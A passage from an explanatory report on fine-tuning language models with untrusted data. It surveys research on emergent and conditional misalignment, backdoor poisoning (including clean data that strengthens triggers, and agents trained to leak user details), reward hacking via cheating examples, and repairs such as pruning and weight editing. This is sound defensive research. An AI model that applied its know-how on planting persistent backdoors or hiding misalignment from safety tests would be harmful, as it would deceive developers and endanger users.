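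|---|---|---|
| Original model against 10-nat teacher | original, 84.7% | original, 71.0% |
| Original model against 20-nat teacher | original, 88.7% | original, 96.0% |
| 10-nat teacher against 20-nat teacher | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

Doubling the length of the conversation halved the average budget per token, from 0.039 to 0.020 nats in the 10-nat case, but the lower average did not make the teacher behave more normally. The share of empty messages stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch. Cohen and colleagues conclude that trainers should track the total divergence over a conversation.

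This may be a failure of imitation, but a perfect copy of human conversation might have allowed it too. A budget of 10 nats can make a behaviour certain only if the reference policy shows it at least once in e^10 conversations, or about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think that teachers in the training data fall silent like this less often than that, which would mean Mixtral gave the behaviour too high a probability. That seems plausible, but they didn't measure the rate in the data. The 10-nat teacher also didn't send empty messages all the time, so the minimum rate for its behaviour is lower than one in 22,000.

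Cohen and colleagues say that the experiment doesn't confirm the whole theorem. Silence is simple and probably earns close to the highest possible reward, but it isn't simple because of that reward, whereas the proof concerns behavior that is. Both Mixtral and the training method were too weak to test that part. The experiment was also small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its teacher had learned to earn much less reward than the others.

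### A pessimistic imitator that asks for help

An earlier paper, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), describes an imitator that avoids the theorem's problem. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it, rather than averaging the hypotheses, and asks an expert with the remaining probability.

Suppose three hypotheses about the experts remain plausible, with equal weights.

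| | Correct the user | Change the subject | Flatter | Ask an expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 90% | 10% | 0% | – |
| Hypothesis B | 80% | 15% | 5% | – |
| Hypothesis C | 85% | 5% | 10% | – |
| Average (ordinary Bayesian) | 85% | 10% | 5% | – |
| Minimum (pessimistic) | 80% | 5% | 0% | 15% |

If any of the three is the truth, the pessimistic imitator never overestimates an action's probability. The KL divergence contains the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference's, so lowering the reference's probabilities can only increase it. Hence

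D(trained model ‖ pessimistic imitator) ≥ D(trained model ‖ experts)

and any policy within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is also within 10 nats of the experts. This is the direction that ordinary imitation fails to control.

In the new year example, one hypothesis gives flattery a probability of zero at the first message of 2027 and the other gives correction a probability of zero, so the imitator asks the expert. The expert corrects the user. This rules out the switch to flattery, which a million demonstrations from 2026 could not do, and the assistant can then continue on its own. The trained model must also be able to ask, because otherwise it would have no permitted action in such situations.

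A hypothesis counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of all hypotheses that are at least as likely, where α is a threshold unrelated to the clean fraction. If the true policy has prior weight w, it stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. With w = 10^−6 and α = 10^−8, that probability is at least 99%.

The imitator asks less and less often as it learns. If θ is its probability of asking at each step, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

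(number of actions) · (24/w + 12) / α³

For two actions and the values above, this bound is about 5 × 10^31. It is finite, so the questions must eventually become rare, but the assistant could ask at every step for far longer than anyone could run it and still stay within the bound.

A small simulation went much better. The imitator had to learn three travel clients' tastes in restaurants from a travel agent, and clients left if the recommendations clearly didn't match them. There were about half a million hypotheses. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. Recommendations were due on about three-eighths of the steps, so it asked for help with about 4% of recommendations.

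The method has serious limitations. It requires the true policy to be among the hypotheses, but no practical set of models is likely to include a human expert's policy. The trainers must also choose α without knowing w. Most importantly, nobody knows how to run the method on anything like a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble might approximate the plausible set, but they are reluctant to recommend this where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the important hypotheses. The ensembles that Rudner and colleagues tested give further reason for doubt. Their members agreed too much in unfamiliar situations, so an imitator built from them would not ask for help when it most needed to.

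### Objections and more practical versions

Staying close to human behaviour also limits what a model can achieve. In a LessWrong discussion of Cohen and colleagues' 2024 paper *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objects that the approach works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. The commenter's example is a cure for malaria, which people can recognize and reward even if the steps that led to it are unlike anything they would have done. Another replies that rewards can't always be extended to new situations either, and that imitation isn't obviously more limited. Cohen and colleagues accept part of the objection. They expect their approach to allow performance somewhat above the human level, but not the best a superhuman system could achieve.

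A commenter in the same discussion suggests a way to catch behaviour like the silent teacher's. A conversation can look nearly normal token by token but very odd in summary, so a penalty could compare the trained model with the reference at both levels. The commenter notes that someone would need to test whether odd summaries get a low probability.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Bayesian weights with a measure of similarity. When a situation is too unlike those the agent has seen, it asks a mentor what to do. The paper proves that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's and that its questions become rarer, even if some mistakes cannot be undone and no situation occurs twice.

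That result needs no prior weights, but it still requires a known set of candidate policies and a measure of distance under which similar situations call for similar actions. It also becomes weak when situations have many independent features. With n features, the bound on the total shortfall over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For n = 10 and a million steps, with constants set to one, the bound is about 530,000, or half a point of reward per step. It would be weaker still for a chatbot, whose prompts vary in far more than ten ways.

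*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents a method that trainers can run on existing models. It takes k models, at least s of which should be safe, but no one has to know which ones.

1. Pick one of the models at random and have it write an answer.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to that answer.
3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all k.
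4. If it is rejected, try again. After R failed attempts, give no answer.

Suppose k = 3 and s = 2, and a corrupted model gives an answer a probability of 50%, while the other two give it 0.1% and 0.2%. The method accepts that answer less than 1% of the time. In general, the chance of a harmful answer is at most R times its average chance under the safest s models. A backdoor would have to be present in more than k − s of the models to escape this limit.

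Kalai and colleagues tried the method on three image sources, one of which hid a credit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would give a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. With R = 4, the method produced a picture for all 30 prompts and none contained a hidden number, though with so few prompts the true failure rate could be as high as 12%. The test was deliberately easy, because the corrupted source gave its own pictures a probability of 100%.

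Long free-form text is much harder for the method, because even two harmless language models may assign very different probabilities to the same long answer. When they do, the method almost always declines to answer. It should work better for short answers with few possibilities, such as yes or no.

The chatbot company could train several reference policies and combine them in this way. But if they all learned from the same 200 demonstrations, they would probably share the same gaps, so their agreement would be weak evidence of what the experts would do. Training each policy on a different part of the untrusted data would make them more independent. That could stop an attacker whose planted examples all landed in one part, but not one who spread a few hundred across every part.

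## Mixing trusted examples into training on bad data

Interleaving needs no reference policy and no change to the loss. The chatbot company would shuffle its experts' corrected answers into the untrusted examples and fine-tune on the mixture. Researchers have tested this mainly as a defence against *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general.

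Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming requests paired with code that had hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect under other conditions, including reinforcement learning on models that reason before they answer. So a few thousand bad answers on one topic could make the company's chatbot give worse answers on every topic.

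### Adding 5% safe data

In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) compared defences that a company could apply when customers fine-tune its models. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on four harmful datasets: code with hidden flaws, and subtly bad legal, medical and security advice. Each training set had 5,400 examples. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions, each in three formats, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers for alignment and coherence on scales from 0 to 100. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

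Three of the defences use trusted material in different ways:

- A KL penalty, calculated on the harmful training examples, keeps the model close to the original one.
- Random interleaving adds ordinary harmless requests and answers, equal to 5% of the training set, or 270 examples.
- Chosen interleaving adds the same number, but picks the examples that best separate an aligned model from misaligned ones.

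To choose examples, Kaczér and colleagues first trained several models to be misaligned, never using the dataset they were defending against. They then gave each candidate example the score

(average loss of the misaligned models − loss of the aligned model) / (loss of the aligned model + ε)

The loss is the average of −ln(probability) over the answer's tokens, and perplexity is e raised to that loss. If an answer has a loss of 1.0 under the aligned model and 1.5 under the misaligned ones, its score is about 0.5. The small constant ε stops answers with an unusually low aligned loss from dominating the ranking. Many of the top-scoring answers were refusals, and adding them made the model less coherent on general questions, so Kaczér and colleagues removed answers that began with phrases such as "sorry" or "cannot".

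The table gives results for the smaller model, averaged over the four datasets.

| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions | Harmful answers on the training topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Random interleaving | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Chosen interleaving | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

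Chosen interleaving cut misalignment on general questions by an average of 94% per dataset, compared with 92% for the KL penalty and 87% for random interleaving. Each result comes from a single training run, so the gap between the first two may be noise. The amount of safe data mattered more. The misalignment rate was 9.6% with 54 chosen examples (1%) and 0.2% when their share was raised to 50%.

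Larger models may need more safe data. Without a defence, the 32-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 30.3% of the time. Adding 5% chosen data lowered that to 4.5%, a little worse than the KL penalty's 2.8%. Getting below 1% took 20% chosen data.

When Kaczér and colleagues raised the share of randomly interleaved examples to 50%, the smaller model's rate of incoherent answers rose to 26%. The rate stayed at 13% when they kept the same kind of prompts but had the original model write the answers, which suggests that the unfamiliar style of the added answers partly caused the increase. The company's experts could therefore do better by lightly editing the chatbot's own answers than by writing new ones.

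The last column of the table matters most for the company, which never wanted its model to learn from its bad data. A model trained on the bad medical advice still gave harmful answers to medical questions 52% of the time after chosen interleaving, about as often as without it. Kaczér and colleagues count this lack of change in interleaving's favour, because they treat harmful answers on the training topic as something a customer may have legitimately wanted to teach.

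### What the KL penalty prevents the model from learning

The KL penalty reduced harm on the training topics, but it discourages every change to the model, good or bad. Kaczér and colleagues tested this with arithmetic in which the symbols had new meanings. For instance, if + and × swap places, 4 + 2 equals 8. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model got 30% to 38% of the problems right on three versions of the task. With the KL penalty it got 0% to 1%, no better than before training, and with chosen interleaving it got 33% to 38%.

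A weaker KL penalty would not have been a good compromise, because misalignment on general questions rose from under 2% to 10.7% when Kaczér and colleagues reduced the penalty's strength from 0.1 to 0.03. It is less clear how often the problem would arise in practice, since the penalty slightly improved accuracy, from 42% to 45%, on questions in Faroese, a language the model barely knew.

The protection may also be short-lived. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues found in 2026 that misalignment spreads after very little further training without the penalty. Soligo and colleagues also found that a model needs smaller parameter changes to become bad in general than to become bad on only one topic, and that the general change is more stable. That would explain why the protection fails so quickly, because becoming bad in general is still the easiest way to fit the bad data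 once the penalty is gone.

### Mixing in the model's descriptions of itself

Safe data can include more than ordinary questions and answers. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that harmful fine-tuning destabilizes a model's character instead of giving it a new, evil one. After such training, most of their models gave inconsistent and often false answers when asked who they were.

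They therefore mixed *self-reports*, in which the model answers questions about itself, into a dataset of unpopular tastes in art that makes GPT-4.1 misaligned. This reduced misalignment more than mixing in ordinary instructions or using *inoculation prompting*, which adds an instruction to misbehave to every bad training example so that the model misbehaves only when given that instruction. Combining self-reports with inoculation prompting worked better than either alone. The comparison covered only one model and one dataset, and at the highest share the self-reports made the training set 50% larger.

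The order of training matters too. When Tagade and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on 2,000 examples of correct financial or medical advice before training it on risky financial advice, it became more misaligned than when trained on the risky advice alone. Training on similar correct advice afterwards worked well, and on GPT-4.1 it lowered an average misalignment score from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08. The company should probably not train on its experts' answers first and the user data last.

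### Misalignment that ordinary questions miss

A low rate on general questions can be misleading. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. They then asked eight standard questions, with and without a system prompt telling the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string.

When trained on 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat, GPT-4o looked aligned on the plain questions but gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under the code-like prompt. These answers included the harmful advice and extreme views seen in ordinary emergent misalignment, and were not about code. Dubiński and colleagues call this *conditional misalignment*, because the bad behaviour appears only when the prompt resembles the bad training data.

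Mixing in harmless chat hid the misalignment much more than it reduced it. With just 10% chat and 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the plain questions, which made it look safe. But under the code-like prompt, raising the share of chat from 10% to 80% lowered its rate of misaligned answers only from 25.0% to 22.3%. For GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 43.3% to 31.2%.

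Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training on bad data shifts a model's behaviour everywhere and also teaches it to behave badly in contexts like those of the bad examples. Harmless chat counters the general shift because it shows good behaviour on ordinary prompts. It does little to counter the context-specific behaviour because it contains no code templates.

Mixing in safe data of the same kind as the bad data can still leave a model misaligned on prompts that resemble the bad data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of harmful and harmless recipes. The harmful ones were for fish or seafood and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the harmless ones were for other dishes. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to the plain questions and did as well as the original model on a test of truthfulness. But it gave misaligned answers to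 8.7% of messages from a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and to 4.3% of questions about making quick money in the maritime industry. The harmless recipes had no fish in them, so they could not teach the model that fish recipes should be safe too.

Kaczér and colleagues' interleaving method is also a form of data mixing, as Dubiński and colleagues point out, so it could hide misalignment in the same way. The 94% cut applies to questions unlike the bad data. The method did not reduce harmful answers on the training topics, which is consistent with hidden misalignment.

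Training on the safe data afterwards left much less misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 examples of harmless chat. Under the code-like prompt, the model then gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, or about 10 answers in 2,400, compared with none for the original model. These answers were concentrated in two of the eight questions. A test with 100 answers would probably miss misalignment this rare.

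Reports of much quicker recoveries call for caution, because differences in answer length may explain some of them. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. About 40 safe examples seemed to restore good behaviour, and a second round of risky advice then had little effect. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could make the repaired model misaligned again. The model may have learned to associate good behaviour with long answers. If the company's experts write longer answers than its chatbot does, its own tests could be misleading in the same way.

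### Clean examples that strengthen a backdoor

In the experiments so far, clean data either reduced misalignment or hid it. Clean data can also create a backdoor that the planted examples could not create alone. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) names this effect after the belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

Their main experiment relies on *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output has no visible connection to the trait. It works when both models start from the same original model. Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. After training on 5,000 of these lists, a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B never answered ordinary questions in German.

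Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for users with other names or no name. The new student answered Michael in German 72% of the time and still answered everyone else in English.

Longer training doesn't explain this. A student trained on the planted lists alone, for as many steps as the full mixture took, never answered in German, and one trained on 100,000 planted lists answered in German at most 4% of the time. With the training set fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate was 0% both when all of them were planted and when none were. It peaked at 59% when 30% were planted, though a repeat of that setting gave only 37%.

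The table compares this with the other experiments. The rates are for prompts or images that contain the trigger.

| Planted examples | Behaviour measured | Planted examples alone | With clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 number lists for Michael | answers in German | 0% | 72.0% (100,000 added) |
| 600 outdated bird names for Michael | writes like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% (20,000 added) |
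| 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, with a white patch and the label 7 | labels other patched digits 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% (9,000 added) |
| Answers that cheat on a task, with a system prompt that invites cheating | gives misaligned answers | 6.7% (970 planted) | 15.7% (194 planted, 776 clean) |

The bird names came from a book published in 1838, so this experiment used no teacher model and no subliminal learning. In the clean examples, users called James or Alice were given names from the same book that are still in use. The 71.9% figure is probably too high, because the AI judge was lenient. Clarke and colleagues checked 220 answers that the judge had counted as 19th-century in a related set of runs, and found a consistent 19th-century character in only 55.5% of them.

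In the digit experiment, clean data both helped and harmed. A small network trained only on the planted data labelled 83.5% of the digits 0 to 4 as 7 even when they had no patch, so the attack was easy to notice. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits 0 to 4 corrected these errors, but it also trained the network to rely on the patch, even on the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, which the attacker had never altered.

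The cheating experiment is the most worrying for AI developers, because some of them use inoculation prompting and mix the resulting examples with ordinary data. The planted examples had a system prompt that made passing the grading script the only goal. The model became more misaligned after training on 194 of these examples mixed with clean ones than after training on 970 of them alone. Under a normal system prompt, its misalignment rate was 4.5%, about the same as the original model's, so an ordinary safety test would have found nothing. A new system prompt that only resembled the cheating one raised the rate to 9.5%.

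These results differ from those of Souly and colleagues, whose poisoning attack worked regardless of how much clean data there was. The results of Clarke and colleagues are also limited because they used small models and data designed for the experiments, and mostly trained a small add-on to each model (a *LoRA adapter*) rather than all of its parameters. Training all the parameters also produced the German backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, but in six of nine runs it disappeared as training continued.

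The attack also needs a minimum number of planted examples. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 planted lists had no effect on Qwen3-8B, but 500 made it answer Michael in German 18% of the time. With about 50,000 planted lists, Gemma learned the backdoor without any clean data. Clean data made the difference only between these two limits, which are far apart.

### Which clean examples have the effect

The effect is strongest when the clean examples closely match the planted ones but lack the trigger and the unwanted behaviour. In the cheating experiment, Clarke and colleagues kept the planted examples at 20% and changed the rest.

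| Clean data | Misaligned answers under the cheating prompt |
|---|---|
| The original model's answers to similar tasks | 15.7% |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 9.7% |
| Coding instructions (CodeAlpaca) | 8.8% |
| Science and logic questions (Open-Platypus) | 7.6% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 6.0% |
| None | 6.7% |

With the number lists, general instructions alone had no effect, and the student never answered in German. Replacing half of the clean lists with instructions lowered the rate of German answers from 34% to 28% or 10%, depending on who wrote the responses. With the bird names, the most effective clean data gave modern names for the same birds as the planted examples. Names of other birds had a weaker effect, and general instructions had almost none.

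The German answers depended on the trigger. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from every prompt in nine versions of the number experiment, the rate of German answers fell to 0% in all nine, including some where it had been above 90%.

General instructions are not always harmless, though. In another experiment, training on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice made Qwen3-8B misaligned on about 19% to 25% of general questions. Adding 30,000 general instructions brought this down to 3% to 6%, close to the original model's 5%. But when the same risky examples came with a system prompt telling the model to be evil, the model trained on the mixture was misaligned on 49% to 54% of questions asked under that prompt. The risky examples were already harmful without the clean data, as in the work of Dubiński and colleagues, and adding the clean data confined the harm to questions asked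 under the evil prompt.

### A regression with two features

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple model, *ridge regression*, which fits a straight-line relationship while penalizing large coefficients. It has two input features. One stands for the task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and the other for the trigger, such as the name Michael. The predicted amount of the unwanted trait is

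prediction = t · (task feature) + g · (trigger feature)

and training chooses the coefficients t and g to minimize

sum of squared errors + λ · (t² + g²)

The penalty λ keeps the student close to the original model. The task affects nearly everything about an example, while the trigger is just one word, so suppose the task feature is 3 and the trigger feature is 1.

In the planted examples, both features are always present and the trait is 1, so the regression fits them when 3t + g is close to 1. Attributing the trait entirely to the trigger, with t = 0 and g = 1, gives a penalty of λ. Setting t = 0.3 and g = 0.1 fits the examples equally well with a penalty of λ · (0.09 + 0.01), a tenth as large, so the regression favors this solution. On an ordinary chat prompt that contains the trigger but not the task, it then predicts a trait value of 0.1, which may be too little to notice.

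The clean examples have a task feature of 3, a trigger feature of 0 and none of the trait. With t = 0.3, the regression would wrongly predict 0.9 for each of them. Avoiding these errors requires lowering t towards 0, and g must then rise towards 1 to keep fitting the planted examples. The regression now predicts nearly the whole trait for the same chat prompt, although the planted examples are unchanged.

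In general, with n_p planted and n_c clean examples, the share of the trait that the trigger alone produces is

1 / ( 1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c) )

where a is λ divided by the square of the task feature, and c is λ divided by the square of the trigger feature. The number q measures how closely the clean task matches the planted one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. With λ = 1 and 100 planted examples, a is 1/9, c is 1 and the formula gives the following shares.

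| Clean examples | Same task (q = 1) | Loosely related (q = 0.1) | Unrelated (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

This matches the main pattern in the experiments, where clean data has more effect the more closely it matches the planted data, and unrelated data has no effect. The formula also explains why some minimum number of planted examples is needed, because no amount of clean data can raise the share above 1/(1 + c/n_p).

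The result depends on the trigger being the weaker feature. If the two values were reversed, the planted examples alone would tie 0.9 of the trait to the trigger, and clean data could add little. A conspicuous trigger, such as a long and unusual system prompt, may therefore work without dilution.

Clarke and colleagues present the regression as a hypothesis, and it is much simpler than a neural network. It can't explain why 50,000 planted lists worked on Gemma without clean data, because in the regression, adding planted examples alone never raises the share above 0.1. It also doesn't model training batches, whose size affected the results. With 500 planted lists, the backdoor tended to weaken when there was less than about one planted list per batch.

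### Choosing which trusted examples to add

The regression suggests what kind of trusted example would weaken a backdoor. Take the last row of the table, with 100 planted examples and 100 clean ones of the same task, where the trigger produces 0.98 of the trait. The company could add 100 more examples of three different kinds:

- the same task without the trigger, answered properly, which leaves the share at about 0.99
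- the same task with the trigger, answered properly, which lowers it to 0.49
- ordinary chat with the trigger, answered properly, which lowers it to 0.33

In the simplified regression, only examples that contain the trigger help, and a handful would not be enough. With 10 such chat examples instead of 100, the share would still be 0.82. The experiments did not test such examples, but the recipe results are consistent with this. Safe recipes for other dishes did not fix the problem with fish, so the obvious remedy is to add safe recipes for fish.

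The company doesn't know which features an attacker has used as triggers, or which happen to accompany its users' worst ratings. It can still avoid the most predictable gaps by having its experts answer real prompts from the untrusted data instead of inventing their own. A simple random sample of 200 would probably miss rare kinds of prompt, so the experts would do better to take some prompts from every source, topic, language and format, with more from those the company trusts least. This sampling wouldn't find a secret phrase, but would cover accidental cues such as code templates.

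The trusted answers should also resemble the rest of the data in everything but quality. If all of them came with a particular system prompt, or were twice as long as the chatbot's usual answers, the model could learn to behave well only in that setting. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardizing features that identify a source, such as templates and tags, before mixing data from several sources. They haven't tested this, but it follows from their finding that the backdoor disappears when the names are removed.

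The company also has to test a model trained on the full mixture, because bad data may cause problems only when mixed with other data. Someone who examined the 5,000 planted number lists would have seen only numbers, and a model trained on them alone would have passed every test. Even in a model trained on the mixture, the German backdoor would have stayed hidden unless a test prompt happened to mention Michael. The company has a better chance of finding accidental cues, because it can put its standard safety questions into the formats and system prompts that appear in its own training data. Dubiński and colleagues found the misalignment from insecure code this way, but they knew which part of the data was bad.

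## Repairing a poisoned model with clean data afterwards

The chatbot company may discover only after training that someone planted ratings in its data, or it may have built on a downloaded model that already had a backdoor. It could try to repair the model by training it further on examples it trusts. In GPT-4o, further training on harmless chat removed most of the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused. But a backdoor can be much harder to remove, because the clean data doesn't contain its trigger.

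A model with two adjustable numbers, a and b, shows the problem. Suppose the probability of a harmful answer is

P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b·t))

where t is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. With a = −5 and b = 10, the model gives harmful answers to 0.7% of ordinary prompts and 99.3% of triggered ones. In clean examples t is always 0, so training on them never changes b. It can weaken the backdoor only by lowering a, and the model already behaves so well on ordinary prompts that there is almost no error to correct. With a step size of 1, gradient descent on clean examples takes about 22,000 steps to bring the harmful rate on triggered prompts down to 50%. If the examples contained the trigger and had good answers, it would take three.

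In a real network, triggered and ordinary prompts use many of the same parameters, so training on clean data can damage a backdoor by accident. In experiments, the results have ranged from complete removal of the backdoor to no effect.

### Why the number of planted examples matters more than their share

In the two-number model, only planted examples change b, which also suggests why large amounts of clean data don't stop a backdoor from forming. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. The backdoor reached a success rate of 80% with 50 to 90 planted examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on planted data, because packing many planted examples into each batch made the attack less efficient. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which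 may offset the extra clean data they are trained on.

The threshold for installing a backdoor can be sharp. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained customer-service agents on data that included planted demonstrations of leaking a user's details. The backdoor never worked with 40 planted demonstrations, worked 1% of the time with 80, and worked 97% of the time with 100. A filter that removed 60% of 100 planted demonstrations would have left 40 and prevented this backdoor, but one that removed 60% of 250 would have left 100, enough to install it.

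### Fine-tuning on clean data alone

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues reported that backdoors in models from Anthropic's Claude family could survive standard safety training. Souly and colleagues recount that the backdoors were more persistent in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective repair tested, especially on smaller models. Adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour, may have taught the models to recognize their triggers better instead of removing the behaviour.

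*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared a simple backdoor with one designed to survive later training. Both made small models refuse to classify the sentiment of a text. The defender first fine-tuned each model on clean examples of the same task, a favourable case for repair, and then on mathematics and programming. The table shows how often each backdoor worked.

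| Model | Simple, before repair | Simple, after clean examples of the task | Persistent, after clean examples of the task | Persistent, after mathematics and programming too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 100% | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 46% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 87% | 4% | 100% | 100% |

Clean fine-tuning nearly erased the simple backdoor in two of the three models, so a defender who tested a repair only on simple backdoors could greatly overestimate how well it works on persistent ones. Training that preserves a model's skills can also preserve its backdoor. The defender mixed clean sentiment examples into the mathematics and programming training so that the model wouldn't forget the sentiment task. When Cui and colleagues left those examples out for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the persistent backdoor's success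 rate fell to 67%, but accuracy on the sentiment task fell from 88% to 81%.

Very long training on clean data can nearly remove an ordinary backdoor. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on planted examples and then on harmless instructions, and the backdoor had almost disappeared after 100,000 examples. In a model still at the text-prediction stage, a backdoor faded much more slowly. As it faded, the model quickly stopped reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, which made the backdoor harder to discover by accident.

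Agents have been harder to repair. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned heavily poisoned agents on up to 5,000 clean examples of customer service and general tool use, but the agents still leaked data on more than 90% of triggered tasks. They also fine-tuned poisoned web-browsing agents on clean examples from the same collection as the poisoned data, and the backdoor still worked every time.

Reinforcement learning didn't stop the leaks either. The researchers rewarded a poisoned customer-service agent for completing 200 clean tasks. After three passes through them, its success rate on ordinary tasks had risen from 35.4% to 45.3%, but it still leaked data on 99.6% of triggered tasks. Even if the training had included the trigger, it might not have been enough, because the agent could leak the data and still earn the full reward for completing the task.

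### Pruning and distillation

Researchers working on image classifiers had found a reason for some of these failures years earlier. A backdoor may depend on neurons that stay inactive on clean images. Such neurons receive almost no gradient from clean data, much like b in the two-number model, so fine-tuning leaves them as they are. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) therefore describes a repair in two steps:

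1. Run clean images through the network and remove the neurons that respond least.
2. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean images to recover any lost accuracy.

This completely removed most of the backdoors designed to produce a particular wrong answer, and accuracy on clean data fell by at most 0.2%. An attacker who expects pruning can make the backdoor use the same neurons that ordinary images activate. But fine-tuning on clean data then changes those neurons too, and against such attacks fine-tuning alone worked as well as fine-tuning with pruning.

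*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes attempts to make clean fine-tuning disturb the network more. One added random noise to the clean images, and another tested 71 ways of altering them and combined the best six. The overview also covers *attention distillation*, which Yige Li and colleagues proposed in 2021 because fine-tuning alone is unreliable. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the poisoned network on clean images, then trains the original to match the copy's attention maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect each layer. Li's team needed clean images equal to about 5% of the training data. The method never shows the network a trigger, so it can disturb the backdoor only indirectly, through the matching.

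Pruning has been less successful in at least one modern system. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) used 27,500 clean examples to try to repair the component that finds documents for a search agent. With or without pruning, most of the trigger's damage to answer quality remained.

### Training against a known trigger or a known behaviour

If the company learned the secret phrase, it could add the phrase to the prompts of its 200 trusted examples and keep the experts' answers. The model would then learn to respond as if the phrase weren't there. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) compared this with other repairs on two models with 4 billion parameters each. It tested six backdoors, which made the models insult the user, refuse harmless requests or insert a secret key into computer code. The table shows how often the backdoors still worked,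 on average.

| Repair | Must the defender know the trigger? | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Clean fine-tuning | no | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| Clean fine-tuning with a smoothness penalty (CROW) | no | 5.0% | 63.3% |
| Suppressing suspicious components, then fine-tuning (BD-VAX) | no | 37.6% | 27.8% |
| Fine-tuning on prompts with the trigger and normal answers | yes | 29.4% | 29.6% |
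| Editing the weights (NEEDLE) | yes | 1.7% | 5.0% |

CROW's penalty discourages abrupt changes between neighbouring layers. CROW did well on Gemma, but the model lost about 15% of its performance on standard tests, and the share of harmful requests to which it gave harmful answers rose by almost 20 percentage points. BD-VAX is closer to pruning. It compares clean and deliberately backdoored versions of the model to find the components that a backdoor is likely to use.

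The average of about 30% for training on the known trigger combines very different results. The insults and false refusals fell to 1% or less, but the models still inserted the secret key in 84% to 92% of cases. This is likely because Kim and colleagues added the trigger to general instructions, while the key appears only in response to coding requests. Even with the right trigger, the repair examples probably have to cover the kind of task on which the backdoor acts.

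NEEDLE avoids further training by editing the weights directly:

1. Record the model's internal activations on prompts with and without the trigger. The average difference at each layer gives a direction associated with the backdoor.
2. Change the weights of the middle and later layers so that they can no longer add anything in that direction.
3. Protect the directions that the model uses when it refuses harmful requests, since they overlap with the backdoor's.

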